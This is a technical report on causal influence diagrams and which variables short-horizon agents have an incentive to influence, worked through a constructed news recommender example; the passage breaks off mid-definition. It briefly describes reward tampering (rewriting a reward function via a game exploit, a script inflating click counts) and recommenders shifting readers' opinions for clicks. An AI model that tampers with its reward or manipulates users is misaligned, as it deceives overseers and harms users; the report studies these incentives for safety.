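# Causal influence diagrams and what short-horizon agents have an incentive to influence

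## The question and the terms it needs

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for an agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and its arrows show which of these causally influence which. AI safety researchers use CIDs to work out which parts of the world a machine learning system could gain reward by changing. They don't need to know how the system works inside, only what it optimises and how the variables around it depend on one another. This report is about agents that are trained to optimise reward over a brief episode but whose actions have effects that outlast it.

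Suppose a news recommender's training counts only the clicks in today's session. An article it shows today may still change the reader's opinions, and so affect what they click tomorrow. Does the recommender have an incentive to cause that change, given that tomorrow's clicks add nothing to the score for today's choice? The answer is mostly no, but that doesn't settle whether the recommender will change its readers' opinions.

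### Effects, incentives and aims

An action's effects depend only on how the world works. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), exercise makes people fit and also dirties their gym clothes. Dirtying the clothes some other way would not make anyone fitter, so a person who exercises for fitness has no use for the dirt. The dirt is a side effect, which is a change the agent causes even though changing that variable does nothing for its reward. A lasting effect is a change that persists after the episode ends, whether or not the agent gains from it.

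Whether the objective rewards changing something depends on both the world and the reward. The same 2019 report describes a question-answering system that earns reward when its answers turn out correct. If people respect the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail as a result, which would earn the system its reward. The system can therefore gain by influencing the state of the world, whereas there was nothing to gain by influencing the gym clothes.

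A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. Incentive analysis describes the policies that would score best, but training may produce something else, so what a trained policy tries to change is a separate, empirical question. Everitt and colleagues concede that their assumption of perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. A later essay by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, lists limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm, and the interface between agent and environment as other influences on behaviour. The essay also mentions a hypothetical from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that gives "tries" a usable meaning. An agent is trying to influence a variable if it would act differently were its decision unable to influence that variable.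 A recommender that would show the same article even to readers whose opinions could not change is not trying to change opinions.

Confusing these questions leads to two mistakes. Someone who sees a recommender polarise its readers may conclude that polarisation increases its reward, when it may be a by-product of maximising today's clicks. Someone else may read a proof that the recommender has no incentive to change opinions and conclude that it won't change them, which seems the more dangerous mistake in practice. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) warn against this second mistake in *Agent Incentives*. Their definition excludes side effects, and they note that every optimal policy might influence a variable in a particular way even though no reward depends on it.

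### Reinforcement learning terms

The vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. They interact in discrete time steps. At step $t$, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, a single number, and is in a new state, $S_{t+1}$. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a recommender's readers have opinions that can change, those opinions are part of the state even if the recommender never observes them.

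The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This therefore includes the computation of the reward, no matter how well the agent knows it, because the reward defines the task. If an agent can interfere with that computation, reward tampering becomes possible, which needs separate treatment.

An episode is the stretch of time over which the designer sums rewards when optimising the agent's actions. If the last step is $T$, the sum that the agent is to maximise from step $t$ onwards, its return, is

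$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T .$$

The usual examples of episodes are games and trips through a maze. Each episode is followed by a reset, and in the textbook's words "the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended." This is true of a maze, but it fails when an episode has effects that last into the next one, as when a recommender's reader comes back the next day with different opinions. The reset is an assumption about the world that the training procedure does not enforce.

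The horizon is how many steps of future reward count when an action is optimised. It need not match the length of the episode. For example, an episode might run for a hundred steps while the training procedure credits each action with only the next reward.

Designers can also fade future rewards out gradually, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

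With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one is weighted at about 35 per cent of the next one's weight. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward, $R_{t+1}$, counts. Choosing each action to maximise only its immediate reward is called myopic optimisation.

One of the textbook's examples shows the effect of myopic optimisation. A battery-powered robot collects empty cans in an office. When its charge is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go home to recharge. Waiting brings in some cans on average, while going home has a reward of zero and helps only later, when a full battery lets the robot search. A robot with $\gamma = 0$ therefore never recharges, because waiting always has a higher immediate reward than going home. Its searching still drains the battery, even though it has no reason to care about its future charge.

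### Nodes and arrows

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every arrow points one way and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, $X$ is a parent of $Y$. A chain of arrows is called a directed path, and any node that a directed path from $X$ reaches is a descendant of $X$. A CID has three types of node.

- Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Authors usually draw them as squares or rectangles.
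- Utility nodes stand for what the agent is to maximise, such as a reward. They appear as diamonds or octagons.
- Chance nodes stand for everything else, and appear as circles or rounded boxes. The 2021 paper prefers the name structure nodes.

In a diagram of a reinforcement learning problem, actions are decision nodes, rewards are utility nodes, and states are chance nodes. The 2021 definition by Everitt and colleagues does not allow arrows out of utility nodes. The 2019 report allowed them, on the ground that a ban makes some sequential problems awkward to draw.

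An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. If someone forces the alarm to ring, the company will call, but this won't make a burglar appear. Intervening on a node can affect its descendants but never its ancestors. Arrows into a decision node, often dotted, are called information links and show what the agent knows when it chooses.

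The 2019 report's running example has all of these parts. A system recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). Fitness depends on calorie intake and physical activity, so both have arrows into it. The system cannot observe physical activity, but it can observe the step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity influences the step count, so a solid arrow runs from activity to step count. A dotted arrow runs from step count to the decision because the system observes the step count when it makes its recommendation.

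None of this involves numbers yet. To get a full model, the analyst adds a probability distribution for every chance and utility node given its parents, and leaves the decision open. The policy $\pi$ fills that gap by giving the probability of each decision in light of the available information. The model and the policy together fix the expected utility

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U} U \;\Big|\; \pi\Big],$$

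where the sum runs over all the utility nodes. An optimal policy is one that makes $V^{\pi}$ as large as possible. The same graph fits many different sets of numbers, which is convenient, since an analyst often knows roughly what influences what and seldom knows by how much. But the analyst does have to get the arrows right, and Everitt and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

The results in the 2019 and 2021 papers apply only to diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to represent a longer interaction in that form. The analyst can hold every other decision to a fixed policy, but this is wrong when those decisions would adapt. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but this hides which action an incentive belongs to.

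Their example of a problem caused by adaptation is the actor-critic architecture, a common design in which one component, the actor, picks actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's objective is a good score, which is the critic's prediction and does not causally depend on the state that the action brings about. Under the single-agent analysis, the actor therefore has no incentive to control that state. Yet it behaves as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward, because the critic learns to predict the actual reward. Whether the analysis shows an incentive can therefore depend on which learning components the diagram includes and which of them may adapt.

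### Where the method comes from

Influence diagrams began in decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson set them out in a 1984 paper to help people make better decisions. Pearl's causal graphs came from separate work on what happens when someone intervenes on a variable. Several authors had already given influence diagrams some causal content, though often only for the variables downstream of a decision. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues required every arrow to be causal and put the diagrams to a new use, predicting what a machine learning system has an incentive to observe or influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the first definition was too broad, because it gave a chess program an incentive regarding its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program could not bring that about. They proposed a narrower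 notion, limited to what the agent's decision can actually affect. The 2021 paper renamed it the instrumental control incentive, which is present when an optimal agent's expected utility depends on its decision's influence on a given variable.

### A constructed example

The 2021 paper discusses a recommender whose designers want clicks but do not want it to make users' clicks more predictable by showing them polarising posts. The example here is a simplified version with invented numbers.

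A news recommender shows a reader one article per session, either balanced or partisan. Its reward is the number of clicks. Each session is one episode, and the recommender makes only one choice per episode, so maximising reward over the episode is the same as optimising myopically. The balanced article doesn't shift the reader's opinions, but the partisan article sometimes does, and the shift lasts into the next session. The expected number of clicks in that session depends only on whether the reader's opinions have shifted.

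| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected clicks this session, balanced article | 0.56 |
| Expected clicks this session, partisan article | 0.55 |
| Probability that the partisan article shifts opinions | 0.3 |
| Expected clicks next session, opinions not shifted | 0.5 |
| Expected clicks next session, opinions shifted | 0.8 |

The first steps of the analysis are to draw the diagram for a case like this, read the incentives off it and set the horizon. The next are to judge the lasting effects that remain and choose a training objective that removes any incentive to tamper with the reward. The last is to check that training produces the agent assumed in the diagram.

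## Drawing the diagram

A result proved for a diagram applies to a real system only if the diagram represents that system correctly. Many causal relationships follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective, as Everitt and colleagues note in the 2021 paper. The others concern the world, and the analyst has to use judgement to model them. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues left systematic modelling principles to future work, so the steps below are a provisional procedure rather than an established standard.

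1. Name the decision and what the agent can observe when it makes it. The recommender decides which article to show. It observes a profile built from the reader's past clicks, but not the reader's opinions.
2. Unroll time into steps. Opinions affect clicks, clicks affect later recommendations, and recommendations affect opinions. That is a loop, which a CID cannot contain. Giving each variable a separate node for each session removes it.
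3. Mark which rewards the optimiser adds up when it adjusts this decision. Only these become utility nodes, whatever else the designers care about or the system records.
4. Add the process that computes the reward. The implemented reward function, the sensors that feed it and any human rater each get a node of their own.
5. Add the variables that persist after the last counted reward. They can't affect the score, so it is tempting to leave them out, but without them the diagram cannot show any lasting effects.
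6. Draw every causal arrow. For each pair of nodes, ask whether changing one would change the other if everything else stayed fixed.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) recommends choosing variables so that it is clear how to measure each one and how to intervene on it. Each variable's values should cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. "Shows a partisan article" and "shows a balanced article" are therefore two values of one node.

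### The recommender as a list of arrows

Let $O_1$ be the reader's opinions before the first session, $M$ the profile, $A_1$ the article and $C_1$ the clicks in that session. A counting program $K$ turns the clicks into the reward $R_1$. The reader then has opinions $O_2$ and makes $C_2$ clicks in the second session. The recommender follows a fixed rule in the second session, so $A_1$ is the only decision. If only the first session's clicks count, $R_1$ is the only utility node and the arrows are:

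- $O_1 \to M$, because the profile reflects the reader's opinions;
- $M \to A_1$, an information link;
- $O_1 \to C_1$ and $A_1 \to C_1$, because clicks depend on the reader and on the article;
- $C_1 \to R_1$ and $K \to R_1$, because the program computes the reward from the clicks;
- $O_1 \to O_2$ and $A_1 \to O_2$, because the article may shift the reader's opinions;
- $O_2 \to C_2$, because the new opinions affect later clicks.

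If the clicks of both sessions count, there is a second utility node, $R_2$. All nine arrows stay and there are two more:

- $C_2 \to R_2$, because the second session's clicks now earn reward;
- $K \to R_2$, because the same program counts them.

Both versions have the same reader, whose opinions the article can shift. In the two-session version, a chain of arrows, $A_1 \to O_2 \to C_2 \to R_2$, runs from the decision through the reader's opinions to a reward. Such a chain meets the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive. In the one-session version, the chain stops at $C_2$, which earns no reward. The recommender in the 2021 paper is closer to the two-session version because it shows a series of posts, and the opinions it influences affect clicks that are rewarded.

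### Why the arrows must be causal

A diagram can give the right probabilities and still miss an agent's incentives. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of the same situation, in which a decision $D$ affects a variable $X$, and $X$ affects the utility $U$. One diagram includes the arrow $X \to U$ and the other leaves it out. Both give identical joint probabilities under every policy, and both meet the weaker standards of causality found in earlier work on influence diagrams. Only the diagram with the arrow shows that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

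This can happen when $X$ always matches $D$. Suppose that partisan articles always shifted readers' opinions and balanced ones never did. If readers clicked more in the session after a partisan article, the cause might be their new opinions or the article itself, for instance because it ended on a cliffhanger. The recommender's logs would fit both explanations, however many sessions they covered. Under the first explanation, a recommender that counts both sessions gains by shifting opinions, while under the second the shift is a side effect. To tell them apart, someone would have to change readers' opinions without changing the article, or know enough about readers to predict the result.

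The appendix also has two diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow. The probabilities match again, but only the correct diagram shows that an optimal policy may have to respond to a certain variable. The corresponding mistake in the recommender's diagram would be to draw $M \to O_1$ instead of $O_1 \to M$. The profile and the opinions would be just as strongly correlated, but a change in the reader's opinions would no longer affect the profile or the choice of article.

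### What drawing errors cost

A missing arrow can hide an incentive. If the analyst of the two-session recommender forgets $O_2 \to C_2$, the chain from the article through opinions to reward disappears, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the recommender has no incentive to shift opinions. An unnecessary arrow can only add chains, so for control incentives it can at worst cause a false alarm. Drawing the arrow therefore seems wise when in doubt. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible structures. If an incentive appears in only some of them, the analyst knows which arrow to investigate.

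Combining several variables in one node can also cause false alarms. Suppose the one-session diagram had a single node for "the reader's reaction", covering both interest in today's headline and opinions afterwards. The article influences the reaction and the reaction influences today's clicks, so the analysis would flag an incentive to influence the whole node, including the reader's opinions. With two nodes, only interest in the headline lies between the article and the reward.

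A diagram must include the reward process to show how an agent could tamper with it. In 2014 a player called Masterjun showed that the right sequence of moves makes the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could in principle use this to rewrite its reward function and collect the maximum reward without finishing the game. A diagram with nodes only for moves, game states and scores cannot show this. The recommender's diagram includes the counting program $K$ so that it can show tampering. If an article's page could carry a script that inflated the click count, the analyst would add the arrow $A_1 \to K$, and a chain would run from the decision through the program to the reward. The lists above leave that arrow out on the assumption that no article can alter the program. A second assumption is that only the reward depends on how the program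 is written.

### Deciding what is a decision and what is a utility

The decision node is fairly obvious in the recommender, but it may not be in systems with several learning components. Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test for identifying agents, based on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this test, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

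Each variable in the diagram has a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. A decision's mechanism is its policy. Intervening on a mechanism changes it in every episode, so the agent can learn about the change and adapt. An ordinary intervention changes a variable's value in a single episode after learning has settled, so the agent can't adapt.

Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, going right gets it with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. The mouse's policy also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is.

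The experimenter finds the utility by cutting a variable off from everything downstream of it and checking whether the policy still responds to that variable's mechanism. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has nothing downstream in the diagram, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is, so getting the cheese is the utility. A similar check confirms that the mouse's choice is the decision, since its policy would stop adapting if the choice no longer affected anything.

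The same test works on the recommender constructed in the previous section. The experimenter changes the probability that a partisan article shifts opinions, retrains the recommender, and sees whether it picks a different article.

| Expected clicks counted | Balanced | Partisan, shift probability 0.3 | Partisan, shift probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two sessions | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

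When two sessions count, the best choice changes from partisan to balanced if the shift probability falls to zero. The policy adapts to how articles affect opinions, which is what Kenton and colleagues mean by influencing something in a goal-directed way. When only one session counts, the balanced article is best in either case, so the policy doesn't adapt.

The test requires retraining. A frozen policy would keep showing the same article after the change, just as a thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, and generally not the policy it produces.

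The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism, which real training achieves only approximately. Another assumption rules out separate agents with a shared utility. When a human and a robot assistant pursue the same utility, the procedure labels them as a single agent.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of the 2021 paper, raised a more basic objection in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the work. Someone must sort the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables before applying the test, and Carey doubted that there is an objective way to do this for a physical system, for example to decide whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the sorting comes naturally when the same situation repeats many times, and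 that a reflex reflects a "decision" by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' choices. Carey's objection seems strong for animals but weaker for machine learning systems, where training consists of repeated episodes and engineers know which part of the system training adjusts.

Whether a variable is labelled a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer, its blueprint and the correctness of its readings. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes it the utility.

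This also helps with the actor-critic system, where single-agent analysis can miss the incentive to control the state. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of CIDs because a diagram that seemed reasonable missed this incentive by treating only the critic as an agent. The mechanism test identifies two agents, so single-agent incentive analysis does not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also accurate, and it shows the expected incentives.

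The test also reveals a gap in ordinary CIDs. The 2021 paper proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the reader's original opinions. In the diagram of this design, no chain runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the reward. But suppose the designers fitted the model to past clicks from readers whom earlier recommendations had influenced. If readers started reacting to posts differently, the refitted model would make different predictions and the recommender would learn a different policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on readers. The paper warns against building this effect into the predictions, but the diagram is the same whether or not the designers heed the warning. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if the mechanisms of the non-decision variables do not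 depend on other mechanisms, a condition that needs checking when a recommender is trained on its own past data.

### What the method takes for granted

Since a CID has no loops, time has to pass in discrete steps. If a reader and a live feed continuously influence each other, the analyst has to divide their interaction into rounds to represent it. The boundary between agent and environment is also fixed, because each node is either a decision or part of the environment from the start. If an agent could hand its work over to a modified copy of itself, the diagram would already have to include the copy.

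Everitt and colleagues list further limits. CIDs are a poor fit when the outcome of one variable determines how later parts of the graph connect. Decision trees handle such cases better, though less compactly. The method also assumes that the agent reasons causally about its actions. Incentives often depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on the world, so an agent that is mistaken about its situation may act on incentives that an accurate diagram does not show.

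CIDs have also been used to prompt language models. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model write a CID of its task, read it back as text before acting, and revise it along the way. On 4,050 tests involving risky code, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused 47 per cent of the time with this method and 31 per cent with an existing safety prompt. The software checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but does not check whether its arrows are correct. The diagram is meant to help the model anticipate harm, and the experiments do not test what the model's training gave it an incentive to influence.

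## Reading incentives off the diagram

When both sessions count, a chain of arrows runs from the article through the reader's opinions to a reward. Saying exactly what that chain means for the recommender requires definitions, mainly that of the instrumental control incentive, which builds on the older idea of value of control.

### Value of control

A variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how $X$ is set, on top of making its usual decision. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues define this by comparing two maxima. In terms of a policy's expected utility $V^{\pi}$, the condition is

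$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g} V^{\pi}_{g}.$$

Here $g$ is any new rule for setting $X$ from its parents in the diagram, and $V^{\pi}_{g}$ is the expected utility of $\pi$ when $X$ follows that rule. The left side is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with the existing rule for $X$. The right side is the highest it could achieve if it also chose the rule for $X$.

The two-session recommender does best by showing the partisan article, which gets 1.14 expected clicks. If it could set the reader's later opinions directly, it would show the balanced article, which gets 0.56, and still shift the opinions to get another 0.8. The total would be 1.36, so controlling the opinions would add 0.22 expected clicks.

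A variable can have positive value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. Examples are the reader's original opinions $O_1$, which no article shown in the first session can change, and the counting program $K$, which the recommender in the diagram cannot influence. The 2019 report called positive value of control an intervention incentive, which is the overly broad definition from the chess example.

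### The instrumental control incentive

A narrower definition has to isolate the influence of the agent's decision on $X$. Suppose the same reader goes through the two sessions twice, with the same chance events each time. In the first run, the recommender shows the balanced article, and we record the reader's opinions afterwards. In the second run, it shows the partisan article, but just before the second session we reset the reader's opinions to those recorded in the first run. Everything else happens as it would after the partisan article. If this mixed run earns a different number of clicks on average from an ordinary partisan run, then the article's influence on opinions affects the score.

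Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

Making "with the same luck" precise requires a more detailed model than a CID with probabilities attached. A structural causal influence model moves all the randomness into background variables, written $\varepsilon$. Every ordinary variable other than the decision is then a fixed function of its parents and its own background variable, so $\varepsilon$ and the decision together determine all the other variables.

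Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of all the utility nodes, and let $X_d(\varepsilon)$ be the value $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon)$ is the utility that results when $X$ takes that value while the agent otherwise follows its actual policy. Suppose the agent has made the observations $o$. Write $V^{\pi}(o)$ for its ordinary expected utility under the policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}_{X_d}(o)$ for the expected value of the nested counterfactual. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given $o$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

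$$V^{\pi^*}_{X_d}(o) \;\neq\; V^{\pi^*}(o).$$

The 2021 definition, which this condition restates, does not specify where $d$ comes from. The 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision $d$ and some observations that occur with positive probability. Carey's 2024 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, includes a journal-length version of the work, "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact", in which the definition covers sets of variables as well as single ones.

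For the two-session recommender, the optimal policy is to show the partisan article and the alternative $d$ is to show the balanced one.

| Case | First session | Second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced article | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Partisan article | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Partisan article, opinions as after the balanced one | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Partisan article, first-session clicks as for the balanced one | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.15 |

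The 0.59 comes from a 0.3 chance of 0.8 clicks and a 0.7 chance of 0.5. If the reader's opinions were held as they would be after the balanced article, the partisan article's total would fall from 1.14 to 1.05, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Without this influence, the partisan article would be the worse choice, since the balanced article's total is 1.06.

The last row of the table shows that first-session clicks also have an instrumental control incentive, since 1.15 differs from 1.14. The recommender would do better without this influence, because the partisan article reduces today's clicks by 0.01. The definition uses a "not equal" sign, so harmful influence counts as well as helpful.

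An incentive can exist without the agent acting on it. Suppose the balanced article earned 0.66 clicks in the first session instead of 0.56. Its total would be 1.16, and the optimal recommender would show it and leave the reader's opinions unchanged. But if the reader's opinions were those the partisan article would produce, the balanced article's total would be $0.66 + 0.59 = 1.25$. The two sides of the definition still differ, so the incentive remains. The recommender could gain from shifting opinions, but the only article that shifts them earns too few clicks in the first session.

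### The path criterion

The arrows alone show whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The path may end at $X$ if $X$ is itself a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive is present for at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits the arrows.

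The criterion is sound, in that it never rules out an incentive that exists. If no directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility, then either no directed path runs from the decision to $X$, so $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent decides, or none runs from $X$ to any utility, so changing $X$ does not affect the utility. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$, so the two expectations in the definition are equal whatever the numbers in the model.

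The criterion is also complete, meaning that no other rule based on the arrows alone could rule out more. Carey's proof takes any diagram with a suitable path and builds a model that has the incentive. The decision can be 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. The agent's best choice is 1, which is copied along the path through $X$ to the utility, so the agent gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. All of the agent's utility in this model depends on its influence on $X$, so the arrows alone cannot rule out an incentive.

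A missing path therefore proves that there is no incentive, but the presence of a path doesn't prove that there is one. Suppose that shifted opinions made some readers click more in the second session and others less, so that the average stayed at 0.5. Opinions would still affect clicks, so the diagram would keep all its arrows. But the expected number of clicks would be the same with or without the shift, so the recommender would have no incentive to cause it.

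Nobody has established how often a path comes with a real incentive. In causal graphs without agents, variables that the arrows allow to be statistically dependent are dependent for almost all parameter values, and Carey suggests that a similar argument might work for incentives. Until someone makes that argument, it seems sensible to treat a path as a reason to check for an incentive.

The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. The analyst can calculate the strength in the constructed example, 0.09 clicks, only because second-session clicks depend only on opinions. If the partisan article also brought readers back with a cliffhanger, the analyst would need to know how a reader who had seen the cliffhanger would click if they held the opinions they would have had after reading the balanced article. The analyst can't observe this in any actual session. Carey calls such quantities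 cross-world because they combine outcomes of incompatible choices. Estimating them generally requires assumptions that no experiment can test. The proof that a missing path rules out an incentive avoids this difficulty because it holds for any numbers.

### Other incentives

Everitt et al. and Carey also define incentives that concern what information would be useful to an agent, what its decision responds to, and what it changes for any reason.

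| Incentive on $X$ | When it is present | What the diagram must contain | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more by observing $X$ before deciding than without observing it | With an arrow from $X$ to the decision added, $X$ carries information about a utility downstream of the decision | Everitt and colleagues, 2021 |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it also chose how $X$ is set | A directed path from $X$ to a utility, after removing useless information links | Everitt and colleagues, 2021 |
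| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to $X$ would change the decision | A directed path from $X$ to the decision, after removing useless information links | Everitt and colleagues, 2021; extended to sets by Carey |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, expected utility depends on the decision's influence on $X$ | A directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility | Everitt and colleagues, 2021; extended to sets by Carey |
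| Impact incentive | Every optimal policy moves $X$ more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy | Directed paths from the decision to $X$ and to a utility, which may be separate paths | Carey, 2024 |

Information, unlike influence, can travel against the arrows, just as a ringing alarm is evidence of a burglar. To assess value of information, the analyst therefore looks for a path between $X$ and the utility, with arrows pointing either way, and checks whether it is blocked given what the agent already knows, including its own decision. A known variable blocks any path through it unless both neighbouring arrows point into that variable. In that case, the path is closed until the agent knows the variable or something downstream of it. An information link is useless if, by this test, its observation adds nothing about utility. Deleting all such links gives what is called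 the minimal reduction of the diagram.

In the recommender's diagram, the reader's profile $M$ can carry information about today's clicks, because both depend on the reader's original opinions. The link from profile to article therefore stays, and there can be a response incentive on both the profile and the original opinions. The designers probably want this, since it lets the recommender match articles to readers. There can be no response incentive on the counting program $K$, because it has no path to the article, and no instrumental control incentive on it, because the article has no path to $K$.

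An agent can have a response incentive on a variable it never observes. In an example from the 2021 paper, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences grades. Gender has no effect on grades in this hypothetical group, so it doesn't help the predictor, and the response criterion rules out a response incentive on it. Observing race wouldn't improve the predictions either, because the school already provides any information about grades that race could. But race still admits a response incentive, because a change in race could change the school and therefore the prediction. Removing the predictor's access to the school removes this incentive. It also makes race potentially informative, so the predictor might use race if it gained access to it.

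Impact incentives depend on the choice of baseline. In the two-session recommender, suppose the distance is 1 if the reader's opinions differ from what they would have been under the baseline and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy then has an expected distance of 0.3 if the baseline is always showing the balanced article, and 0 if it is always showing the partisan article. The criterion does not require the path to utility to pass through $X$, so it also covers side effects, such as the reader's opinions in the one-session diagram. As printed, the thesis's definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying theorem requires them to be downstream.

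An analyst can check a diagram as small as the recommender's by eye. For larger ones, Everitt and colleagues point to PyCID, an open-source Python library for building and analysing CIDs.

### Several decisions

All these criteria assume a single decision. When an agent makes several, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens only when both dials show 9. An agent that sets the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial's position, but an agent that sets the first to 8 does not, because nothing it does with the second dial will open the lock.

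His extension holds the policies at all other decisions fixed and applies the single-decision definition to the one that remains. The analyst must choose whether to consider only optimal policies, which suits a fully trained system, or every policy the agent might follow. The analyst must also choose whether the incentive has to be present under all of those policies or only some, which gives four definitions of different strength. For the lock, the incentive on the second dial is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

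The path criterion can still rule out all four. The analyst turns every decision except one into a chance node and looks for the path as before. If there is no path, no policy at the other decisions can create an incentive at this one, because any such policy is one way of specifying a chance node's probabilities. If there is a path, whether the incentive exists may depend on the other decisions. Suppose the recommender also chose the second article. Shifting the reader's opinions in the first session might benefit the recommender if it then showed an article that readers with those opinions especially liked, but not if it showed one that everyone liked equally.

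Holding the other policies fixed is risky when they belong to other agents, who may adapt. Everitt and colleagues describe an adversary who becomes more cautious after learning that the agent has better information, so the extra information can leave the agent worse off. Carey adds that if another player observes the agent's policy and responds to it, the agent's policy can affect the other player's through paths missing from the diagram. The single-agent criterion could then rule out an incentive that exists.

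Researchers have found a complete criterion for value of information when one agent makes several decisions, provided the agent never forgets anything it could still use. Carey's thesis makes some progress towards a criterion for agents that do forget, but leaves the general case open.

### Intention

An instrumental control incentive on a variable means that influencing the variable would matter to an optimal agent. It does not explain why the agent chose its action, as the example of the recommender that left opinions alone showed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of such reasons. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to produce that outcome.

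In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

The full definition has two refinements. First, an agent may have several reasons for acting, none of which is enough alone, so Ward and colleagues look for a smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good. Someone might donate to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, and also end up on a mailing list. The set includes the three benefits but not the mailing list, which isn't needed to make the alternative as good. Second, the definition excludes outcomes that chance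 would have produced anyway. A recommender may show addictive videos to keep a user watching, but if the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, the recommender did not intend the extra watch time, because it would have happened whatever the recommender showed.

Carey restates the test for whole variables, without separating the chance cases. If the agent follows $\pi$ and could have followed a worse policy $\hat{\pi}$, it intends to influence the variables in $Y$ if $Y$ is a smallest set, or part of one, for which

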